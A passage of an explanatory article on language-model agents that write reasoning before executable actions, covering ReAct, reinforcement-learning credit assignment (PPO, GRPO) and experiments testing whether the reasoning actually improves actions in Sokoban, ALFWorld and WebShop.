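# Agents that reason before they act: separating reasoning from action in language model output

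## How an agent's output is split into reasoning and action

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to act. The program describes a situation in text, and the model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software then carries out the part of the reply that names an action, such as a move in a game, a click on a web page, or a command on a computer. The program describes the new situation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Each cycle is called a *turn*. In many agents, the model writes each reply in two parts, a practice that spread with ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. The *reasoning block* comes first, usually in ordinary prose, and no software executes it. The *executable action* follows, in a fixed format that a program can read.

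Researchers want to know whether agents act better when they write out their reasoning first, since the extra text takes time and computing power. They also want to know whether a person can learn from the reasoning why the agent acted as it did. Both answers depend on how software treats the reasoning and the action, and on what training rewards.

### One turn of Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can lose the game. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on this puzzle and a few other tasks. The grid below comes from one of their examples. The symbol # is a wall, _ is empty floor, P is the player, X is the box and O is the target.

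```
######
#___O#
#__X_#
###P##
######
######
```

The prompt contains the rules, a list of the four moves, and an instruction for the model to put its thoughts between one pair of tags and its moves between another. The table shows a good reply, written here for illustration, next to the reply of a *no-reasoning variant*, which is the same agent set up to output only the action.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
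|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block | "The box is directly above me. The target is one row up and one column right of the box. I push the box up, walk round to its left side and push it right." | (none) |
| Executable action | Up, Left, Up, Right | Up, Left, Up, Right |
| What the parser extracts | four moves | four moves |
| Result | box on target | box on target |

A *parser* is a short program that finds the answer tags, splits the text between them into moves and passes the moves to the game. It discards the reasoning, so the game responds to the two replies in the same way, and the reasoning can help only by improving the choice of moves. That choice matters even in a grid this small. The reply "Up, Right, Up, Left, Left" is also well formed, but it moves the box into the top left corner, where no push can free it.

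Models do not always produce a reply that the parser can read. They leave out a tag, or name a move that does not exist. Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a reply with a "thoughts" field and an "action" field, and wrote their parser as a function of the reply $v$:

$$f(v)=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } v \text{ names a legal action } a \text{ in the action field}\\ \text{a random legal action} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

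The random move keeps the game going, but any reward that follows is for a move the model never chose. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a textbook-length overview, lists other remedies: ending the attempt at the failed turn, or starting a new one from the state where the failure happened.

Training can also discourage malformed replies with a *format reward*, a small reward for following the required structure or a small penalty for breaking it. *RAGEN* subtracts 0.1 when the tags are missing. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents that receive images instead of text grids, adds 0.5 for every turn with the right structure, compared with 10 for solving the task. A format reward depends only on structure, so under the plain format in the table, a block that reads "I should move" would earn as much as the plan about the box and the target.

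### Notation, and why extra tokens can change the action

At turn $t$ the agent has a context $x_t$, which holds the instructions, the earlier turns and the current observation. It writes reasoning $z_t$ and then an executable action $a_t$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, regarded as a rule that gives a probability to every possible continuation. With reasoning, the agent draws twice. It draws the reasoning $z_t$ from the distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, adds it to the context, and then draws the action $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, z_t)$.

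The no-reasoning variant draws once:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t).$$

(Papers differ in their symbols. In *VAGEN*, for instance, $a_t$ stands for the whole reply and a superscript marks the executable part.)

The chance that a reasoning agent ends up with a given action is an average over all the blocks it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z).$$

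Murphy treats a reasoning model's reasoning as a hidden variable that nobody grades, and describes training as raising the probability of a correct final answer, summed over all the lines of thought that might lead to it.

The reasoning can alter the action because a language model computes each token from all the tokens before it. Once the sentence "The target is one row up and one column right of the box" is in the context, the model can use that relation directly instead of working it out from the raw grid while choosing the first move. The extra tokens also add computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sends each new token through a fixed number of layers, so forty tokens of reasoning mean forty more passes before the first move. Murphy points to theoretical results that such intermediate tokens enlarge the range of functions a transformer can compute,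 and offers "policies with dynamically unrolled computational graphs" as a less human description than "thinking". Sampling is also random, so the same context can produce different blocks of reasoning, which may lead to different actions. Zhai and colleagues include reasoning in their design partly because it helps the agent explore.

Reasoning before acting does not guarantee better actions. The agent may write a false statement about the grid and then choose its moves based on it. The reasoning may also have no effect on the action. This happens when $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$ is the same for every $z$ that the agent writes, because the average above then equals that one distribution.

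It is hard to tell from an agent's output alone whether its reasoning determined its action. Zhai and colleagues split the log-probability of a reply into the part for the reasoning and the part for the action given the reasoning, and averaged each over 1,000 samples. In the household environment ALFWorld, the averages were −20.3 for the reasoning and −0.4 for the action. In their four other tasks, the action's average rounded to 0.0, which means the action had a probability close to 1 once the reasoning was written. The reasoning may have determined the action, but the figures would be the same if the model had been going to take that action whatever it wrote first.

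### The environments that recur

Much of the evidence on this format comes from five test environments.

- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle above, tests planning where mistakes can be permanent.
- FrozenLake is a grid of ice that a player must cross without falling into a hole; in *RAGEN* a move goes the intended way only one time in three and slips sideways otherwise, while *VAGEN* switches the slipping off.
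- The two-armed bandit is a single choice between two named options, such as Phoenix, which always pays 0.15, and Dragon, which pays 1 a quarter of the time and so pays more on average although it usually pays nothing.
- ALFWorld sets household tasks in a simulated home, where the agent has to find and handle objects over many steps.
- WebShop is a simulated online store in which the agent searches, clicks and buys a product to match a written request.

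The last two date from 2021 and 2022 and are still in use. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives them as its examples of tasks where success depends on a chain of linked decisions.

### How training gives credit to the two parts

Prompting an agent to reason leaves its parameters $\theta$ unchanged, while reinforcement learning updates them. The agent attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. The full sequence of turns in one attempt is a *trajectory*, which contains text from both the environment and the agent. *VAGEN* (Wang and colleagues) masks the environment's tokens so that the update applies only to what the agent wrote. Otherwise, long observations that the agent did not write would dominate the learning.

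An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, gives 10 for success and 0 for failure in ALFWorld and WebShop, and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid action. In Sokoban, *RAGEN* gives 10 points for finishing and 1 for a box on its target, and subtracts 0.1 per move, so the four moves in the worked turn earn 10.6. Neither scheme scores the content of the reasoning block.

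The update needs to know how good an attempt was compared with what one could expect. The difference is the *advantage*, written $A$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, works with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the new parameters and its probability under the old ones, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

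averaged over the agent's tokens. The clip limits how far one round of updates can go. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token that had probability 0.10 gains nothing more once it reaches 0.12. With a negative advantage, the push downwards stops at 0.08. PPO gets its expectations from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the coming reward at each point in the text.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic, which by Murphy's account doubles the time and memory that training takes. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and compares them with one another:

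$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If four attempts at the Sokoban grid earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means a solved puzzle, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

GRPO then assigns the attempt's advantage to every token in it. If attempt A has 60 tokens of reasoning and 8 tokens of moves, all 68 receive +1. If attempt B describes the grid correctly and goes wrong only in its last move, the correct description receives −1 along with the bad move. In a solved puzzle from *Sokoban Environment*, a page of RAGEN's documentation, the agent's final block of reasoning is "Move towards the wall to avoid obstacles", which mentions neither the box nor the target, but the next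 three moves push the box onto the target. An outcome reward would reinforce that sentence as strongly as the moves.

The usual GRPO formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so that long attempts do not dominate. Successful attempts of 68 and 272 tokens therefore have the same advantage, but each token of the longer one gets a quarter of the weight. Zhai and colleagues found a related imbalance, in which the long reasoning contributed far more than the short action to the reply's log-probability. They multiplied the reasoning's part by a factor between 0.2 and 0.5, and report that values near 0 or 1 made the agent perform worse.

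If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all four fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group and points out that the task may still matter even though this sample contained no contrast. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, the size used in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, this probability is less than 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results.

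A format penalty can break the silence in an awkward way. Take four failed attempts, one of which also lost 0.1 for a missing tag, and let the penalty count towards the attempt's reward before GRPO compares the group. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.043, and the advantages come out at roughly +0.58 for the three tidy failures and −1.73 for the untidy one. The division by the standard deviation has turned a tiny penalty into a full-sized signal. In a task that the agent almost never solves, much of what it learns may then be how to lay out a reply. (Dr. GRPO, a variant that Murphy describes, leaves out the division because a small standard deviation can make updates unstable.)

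PPO's critic allows the advantage to vary from token to token, since its prediction changes as the text unfolds. Other methods assign credit by turn. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) finds states that several attempts passed through and compares what the agent did next from each, which improved on GRPO by more than 12% in ALFWorld and more than 9% in WebShop. This helps show which turn deserves credit, but the reasoning and action within a turn still share that credit. With an outcome reward, neither a critic nor a turn-level comparison checks whether the reasoning was true.

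Two further terms often accompany the reward. The *KL penalty* subtracts $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This keeps the agent's writing close to the original model's. The *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out, so that it continues to try alternatives. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of only 0.06. *RAGEN*'s basic setup gives both terms a coefficient of 0.001. Both terms apply to each token, and in most replies the reasoning has far more tokens than the action, so they mainly affect the wording of the reasoning. Neither term depends on whether that wording fits the grid.

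### Three ways to take the reasoning away

Researchers study what reasoning contributes by comparing an agent that writes out its reasoning with one that does not. They have made this comparison in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt removal | the model, with no further training | whether the prompt asks for reasoning | Does asking this model to reason improve its actions? |
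| Separate training | the starting model and the training method | whether the agent reasons throughout training and testing | Does reinforcement learning produce a better agent when the agent reasons? |
| Test-time removal | an agent already trained to reason | whether it may write its reasoning when tested | Do this agent's actions now depend on the reasoning it writes? |

Prompt removal is the oldest method and takes the fewest resources. Its result applies only to the model and pair of prompts tested. A model that does badly without reasoning may just not have been trained to answer directly, and such training could improve its performance.

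Training a separate agent without reasoning deals with that objection. Zhai and colleagues did this, as did *RAGEN* and *VAGEN*. *RAGEN* also tracked the length of the reasoning during training, and *VAGEN*'s no-reasoning agent learns to output only the executable action. The no-reasoning agent has all of training to learn in its parameters what the other agent writes out. If the reasoning agent still performs better, that is good evidence that reasoning helps at some stage, though it does not show which. The reasoning agent may choose better actions at test time because of what it has just written, or it may have explored more widely early in training and learned actions that it could now produce without the text.

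Forcing the reasoning block to be empty at test time, with the trained parameters held fixed, tests whether the agent needs the reasoning text when it acts. If the score stays the same, the agent did not need the text. A lower score is harder to interpret. The agent may have lost information it relied on, or it may have done worse because the format was unfamiliar, since every action in training came after some reasoning.

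The three comparisons can give different results for the same agent without contradicting each other. An agent might learn faster because it reasons, yet perform just as well once the reasoning is removed. Another might fail completely when its reasoning block is removed, even though an agent trained without one performs as well as the intact agent.

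## 2022 to 2024: reasoning requested by the prompt

The first agents that reasoned before acting took the format from their prompts. Researchers used *few-shot prompting*. They wrote out a few solved tasks, including the reasoning, and placed them before the new task in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern. If the examples contain no reasoning, the model will usually write none.

### Reasoning without actions, and actions without reasoning

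Chain-of-thought prompting appeared early in 2022. The prompt includes example questions answered with worked steps, so the model writes its own steps before it answers a new question. The model takes no actions, so every fact in its answer comes from its training, and if it invents a fact in one step, no outside information corrects it.

Other agents acted without writing any reasoning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer long-form questions using a text-only web browser. The model learned to imitate people doing the same task. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The agent had commands for searching and browsing, but no separate place to reason between commands.

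*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) came closer to combining reasoning and action. In this work, a language model chooses each step a robot takes to follow an instruction in everyday language, such as fetching a drink in an office kitchen. An earlier system, SayCan, chose steps in much the same way but did not tell the language model whether a step had worked. *Inner Monologue* added short lines of text after each step, reporting whether it had succeeded and which objects were in view. (In the kitchen, a person supplied the object lists.) In 120 kitchen trials, some of which included deliberate interference with the robot, SayCan completed 30.8% of the instructions. Adding success reports raised that to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%.

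Most of this "monologue" is feedback from outside, but the prompt in one version, for a simulated tabletop, also has a line labelled as the robot's thought. This line lists the blocks still out of place and comes directly before the line with the robot's action, so the version used the two-part reply three months before ReAct. It put blocks into matching bowls 82% of the time, against 70% for a version that had only success reports. However, it also received a running list of completed subgoals, so the difference can't be attributed to the thoughts alone.

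### How ReAct adds reasoning to the list of actions

ReAct followed in October 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models*, described it as an enlargement of the set of things an agent may do. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of executable actions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent now chooses from

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}.$$

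Choices from $\mathcal{A}$ work as usual. When the agent chooses something from $\mathcal{L}$, which the paper calls a thought, nothing happens in the environment. The only effect is on the context $c_t$, which grows by the text of the thought:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t).$$

In *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog, Yao and Cao (2022) write that thoughts do not affect the environment but provide information for later reasoning and action. In the ALFWorld version, a thought is a line that starts with "think:", and the only reply is "OK."

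Under this scheme a thought can be its own step, instead of sharing a reply with an action as in the Sokoban example. How often thoughts appear depends on the task. For question answering, Yao and colleagues wrote examples with a thought before every action. The agent could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. In one example, the question is whom the *Simpsons* character Milhouse was named after by his creator.

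| Thought (paraphrased) | Action | What Wikipedia returns |
|---|---|---|
| I only need to find out whom Milhouse is named after | Search[Milhouse] | An opening paragraph without the answer |
| The paragraph does not tell me, so I could look up "named after" | Lookup[named after] | A sentence naming Richard Nixon |
| He was named after Nixon, so that is the answer | Finish[Richard Nixon] | (end) |

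A game of ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, most of them routine, so the examples for long tasks like this contain thoughts only at a few important points, and the model decides when to add one. These thoughts split the goal into parts, note that a part is finished, pick the next part, or use common knowledge about where an object is likely to be (a desk lamp is probably on a desk).

### What the thoughts added

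Yao and colleagues made the no-reasoning variant, called Act, by deleting the thoughts from the same examples. The second and third columns of the table above are therefore the same in both prompts. They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER is a set of claims to label as supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia.

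| Task | Measure | Act | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | exact match with the reference answer | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | accuracy | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld | success, best of six prompts | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | success | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The gains on the two Wikipedia tasks are small. In an appendix test on 500 randomly chosen HotpotQA questions, the same model with ReAct prompts scored 29.4%. If the choice of questions can change the score by two points, a lead of 1.7 points is weak evidence that the thoughts helped.

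ReAct's lead over Act on ALFWorld is much larger, although its size depends on how the prompt is chosen and how the scores are averaged. Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each type of household task, made six prompts from the ordered pairs, and ran each prompt on 134 games. The figures of 45% for Act and 71% for ReAct come from the prompt that scored best for each method on those same games. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and its worst score was 48%, still above Act's best. When both methods used corresponding prompts, ReAct's relative gain ranged from 33% to 90%. Averaging each method's best score on each of the six task types gives 64% for Act and 75% for ReAct, a gap of 11 points instead of 26.

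In the transcripts, Act agents failed to break goals into smaller ones and lost track of where things were. One kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain it. The pattern was similar on WebShop. ReAct raised the share of requested product features that the agent satisfied only from 62.3% to 66.6%, but it raised the share of purchases that met every requirement by ten percentage points. Human experts scored 59.6% on that stricter measure.

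The effect also depended on what the thoughts contained. Yao and colleagues rewrote the ALFWorld examples in the style of Inner Monologue, with frequent thoughts that could only break down the current goal and state the current subgoal. They could not note that a subgoal was complete, choose the next one or guess where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind scored 53%, against 71% for ReAct, and the averages were 48% and 57%. Agents with the restricted thoughts often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal. This counts against the idea that any text before the action is enough. However, the comparison is less controlled than deleting the thoughts, because the restricted version changes both how often thoughts appear and what they contain. It is also a bit unfair to Inner Monologue, whose tabletop prompt did track which blocks remained.

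### Where plain chain of thought did better

Chain-of-thought prompting, which had no access to Wikipedia, scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, two points more than ReAct. On FEVER it scored 56.3%, below ReAct's 60.9%. To see why, Yao and colleagues labelled by hand 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method. In the table, "invented" means that the model stated something false in its facts or reasoning, which researchers call hallucination.

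| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Among correct answers:* invented facts or reasoning along the way | 6% | 14% |
| *Among wrong answers:* reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| *Among wrong answers:* invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| *Among wrong answers:* search found nothing useful | 23% | (no search) |
| *Among wrong answers:* right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

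Looking things up eliminated invented facts as a cause of failure in this sample, but ReAct agents made more reasoning errors. These include a failure particular to ReAct, in which the agent gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most likely next token contributed to this. They also blamed the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which leaves less room to build up an argument. The difference among the correct answers is small, at three of 50 (6%) against seven of 50 (14%), but the difference among the wrong answers is too large to be an accident of sampling.

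Because ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting fail differently, combining them works better than using either alone. One combination runs ReAct first and, if it has no answer after a set number of steps, falls back on a majority vote over 21 chains of thought. It reached 35.1% on HotpotQA. The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct when no answer gets at least half the votes. It reached 64.6% on FEVER.

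### Small models had to be trained into the format

All of these results come from a very large model. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting did worst of four methods on HotpotQA, behind direct answers, chain of thought and Act. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning both to reason and to act from a handful of examples.

The researchers then collected 3,000 trajectories in which the 540-billion-parameter model, prompted with ReAct, had reached a correct answer. They trained the small models to reproduce these trajectories, and did the same for the other three methods. After this training, ReAct was the best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct trajectories beat every prompted method at 62 billion parameters, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method at 540 billion.

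So an unfamiliar format can hold back an agent that reasons as well as one that doesn't. But the experiment is weaker evidence for reasoning than the ranking suggests. Act also improved a great deal, and both methods ended far ahead of direct answers and chain of thought, which got worse soon after training began. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on bare answers or on reasoning alone teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them false, while training on searches teaches it how to find facts. If so, much of the gain comes from looking things up, and the part due to reasoning is ReAct's remaining lead over Act. They also did not test whether the trained model still needed to write its thoughts at test time.

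A later experiment on a different task had similar results. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) trained models to predict what real online shoppers did, with and without synthetic reasoning before each action. When predicting the final outcome, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an F1 score of 33.86% with reasoning and 26.92% without it. F1 balances false alarms against misses. Reasoning also improved the accuracy of predicted actions for most of the models, by 4% to 69% in relative terms.

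### The 2024 challenge

ReAct spread quickly, and for a time few people checked which part of it improved performance. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested it again on ALFWorld with newer models, changing the two example games in the prompt but not the new task.

Several of their changes concern the reasoning. They gathered all the thoughts in each example into one plan at the start, and in a further version removed the names of objects and places from that plan. They reversed the order of the sentences within the thoughts. They also tried *placebo reasoning*, replacing every thought in the examples with a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. Another version inserted two failed actions into each example. Its printed prompt contains no thoughts, so it is a no-reasoning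 variant with mistakes added. A companion version explained each mistake just after it happened.

Other changes left the reasoning intact but took one or both examples from a different type of household task. For instance, an agent with two objects to put away might see examples about heating food. The table gives success rates in percent, measured over 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 games for the others.

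| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Reasoning gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| The same, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Reasoning in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo reasoning | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions, no reasoning | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
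| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from a different task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from a different task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct performs well because the model imitates examples that closely resemble the task, not because it alternates thoughts with actions or because of what the thoughts contain. They see this imitation as a kind of approximate retrieval that only looks like reasoning.

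Part of this is well supported. Putting all the reasoning at the start improved all three OpenAI models by 17 to 20 points, so alternating between reasoning and action is unnecessary in this game and may do harm. When both examples in the prompt came from a different task, every model nearly always failed, even though the tasks share up to 80% of their actions. An agent that could work out a plan from general principles shouldn't fail that often.

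The claim about content, which the placebo row tests, is much weaker. Placebo text moved GPT-3.5-Turbo from 27.6% to 30%, a difference of about three games in 134. But it cut Claude 3 Opus from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18 out of 60, and chance would rarely produce such a large drop. Reversing the sentences, which keeps the information, lowered Claude's score by only about four games. So for Claude, it mattered whether the thoughts in the examples were related to the task. The results still don't show that Claude needed reasoning, since it scored 53.3% when the examples had no thoughts and two added mistakes.

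Replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning with a stock placebo phrase may have made little difference because the model so often failed to turn its reasoning into a valid action. Verma and colleagues report that about 80% of its thoughts were immediately followed by an invalid action, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct.

Verma and colleagues take the small effect of reversed sentences as a sign that models ignore the thoughts, but a model that understood the thoughts would also be unaffected, because the information is the same. They report no results for an action-only agent with mismatched examples. If such an agent collapsed in the same way, the collapse would be evidence about few-shot prompting in general, not reasoning.

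One result has a simpler cause, an error in the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the names of objects in the examples with synonyms. The printed prompt contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", evidently because a search-and-replace that turned "pen" into "ballpointpen" also changed the end of "open". An agent that copied its examples would have issued a command that the game doesn't have.

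### Changing the examples is not the same as removing the reasoning

The deeper difficulty is that Verma and colleagues altered what the model read, while the dispute is about what the model writes. Let $E$ stand for the examples in the prompt and $x$ for the current task and its history. The earlier average over reasoning blocks then becomes

$$P(a \mid E, x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid E, x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid E, x, z).$$

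Replacing $E$ with other examples changes both factors. The agent tends to write different reasoning $z$, and it also acts differently after any given piece of reasoning, because the examples also show things such as how to phrase a command, where soap is usually kept, and what a thorough search looks like. To find out what the agent's own reasoning contributes, one would hold $E$ and $x$ fixed and replace only $z$.

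This affects how to read each row of the table. An agent whose examples put all the reasoning at the start writes its own plan at the start, and that plan stays in the context for the rest of the game. Its success is evidence that the agent doesn't need to alternate reasoning with action, but not that it can do without reasoning. Placebo examples probably lead the agent to write placebo thoughts, which comes closer to removing its reasoning, but they also remove the information that the original thoughts gave about the example games. Claude's drop could come from either loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score could have stayed the same because the agent lost both helpful and misleading thoughts, and the effects cancelled out.

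The same objection applies to ReAct's original comparison. Deleting the thoughts from the examples stops the model from writing its own thoughts, but it also gives the model less information about how to play. Some of the 26-point gain on ALFWorld may therefore come from better instruction in the examples.

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test in which the thoughts given to a model affected its choice of action. The researchers stopped a small Llama model partway through an ALFWorld task, just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple, and inserted different thoughts into an otherwise identical context. With no thought, the model favoured heating the apple but gave some probability to other actions. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and incorrect or conflicting thoughts shifted it towards unsuitable ones. Over all 134 games,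 the average entropy of the model's next action was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them, roughly the difference between choosing among three or four equally likely actions and having nearly settled on one.

### Newer models disagree about whether ReAct helps

The 2024 study did not test an agent without any reasoning, which was the most obvious comparison. The same three researchers, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, added it in the 2025 journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, by running the plain Act prompt. Kim and colleagues published a similar comparison in the same month. Both studies used ALFWorld.

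| Study | Model | No reasoning | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| | GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% |
| | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% |

GPT-4's result is the strongest evidence against ReAct in this literature. It won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. The other three differences in the upper half of the table are small enough to be uncertain, because a success rate near 50% over 60 games has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The journal version prints margins of about 10 points, which would be right for 100 games. It also gives GPT-3.5-Instruct a ReAct score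 of 50.7%, up from 44.7% in the earlier version. With the higher figure, placebo reasoning lowered that model's score by almost ten points instead of four.

In the lower half, ReAct helped all four models, including Llama 3.1 70B by almost 28 points. Kim and colleagues found that it also raised every model's success rate on ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science experiments. In their third environment, a set of old text adventures, three of the four models improved, and the smallest solved nothing with or without ReAct.

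The two studies can't both be describing a general property of these models, because their results differ even for the same model. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt that Bhambri and colleagues tried. It tended to explain why its last action had failed instead of producing a line that the game would accept. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser because they wanted to treat all models alike. Llama 3.1 8B also scored zero, because it repeated incorrect actions until it ran out of steps. With the prompts and software that Kim and colleagues used, GPT-4o won 85.1% of games with ReAct and Llama 3.1 8B won 29.1%.

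WebShop shows the same sensitivity. Every agent that Bhambri and colleagues tested there, with or without reasoning, succeeded less than 9% of the time, and GPT-4o with ReAct succeeded 2.24% of the time. They attribute this to shopping requests that did not resemble the examples. But Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, recorded 81.82% for GPT-4o with ReAct on 55 WebShop tasks. The WebShop scores in the journal version are too close to zero to show much about whether reasoning helps or hurts.

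A difference in format may explain part of the conflict over ALFWorld. Bhambri and colleagues kept the original design, in which a thought is a separate move that receives the reply "OK." In one transcript they print, an agent trying to put down a pencil writes one thought after another about which shelf to try, decides that the room will not accept the pencil, and fails. Kim and colleagues have the agent write a thought and then an action in every turn, so it can't go on thinking instead of acting. Their instructions also spell out that format, whereas the original prompt for GPT models leaves it to be inferred from the examples. Claude could not play the game without an extra instruction to give a single action and always start with the action. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. Function calling, which has models return actions as structured data, deals with some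 of these parsing problems. Nobody has swapped the two set-ups while keeping the model fixed, so the format explanation remains a guess.

Kim and colleagues cite the 2024 challenge to ReAct with approval, and found games that their agents, even with GPT-4o, lost only when they wrote thoughts. In one, the agent needed a bar of soap. It took a bottle of soap from a cabinet, put it back, and then wrote a plan to search the same cabinet again, which led it into a loop. Their alternative, ReflAct, has the agent describe its current state in relation to the goal before it acts, instead of planning the next move. This raised GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld from 85.1% to 93.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%. The content of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal here, but they also rewrote the example in the prompt to match, so the effect of what the model wrote again can't be separated from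 the effect of what it read.

The benefit does not hold everywhere. *MetaAct* (2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, with the same model, examples and limits for both. Each solved three tasks. ReflAct earned more partial credit (31.9 points against 27.5) and took 27% fewer steps, but it used more tokens. It also did not prevent the agent from making an irreversible mistake that ends many of these tasks. A version that restricted which actions the agent could take solved 18 tasks.

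By 2025 researchers were also giving ReAct prompts to models already trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues compared such models with ordinary ones on 55 tasks in ALFWorld and on a separate test in which the models wrote plans. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced correct plans 93.64% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. In ALFWorld, where both had ReAct prompts and could react to what they found, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, 89.09% to 83.64%.

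## 2024 to early 2025: reasoning that degrades when only actions are rewarded

Reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, while prompting can only elicit reasoning. In 2024 and early 2025, researchers trained agents on complete replies, usually with rewards that depended only on the action or the final answer. The reasoning improved on some tasks, but on some harder ones it became unrelated to what the agent was looking at.

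### Training thoughts and actions together

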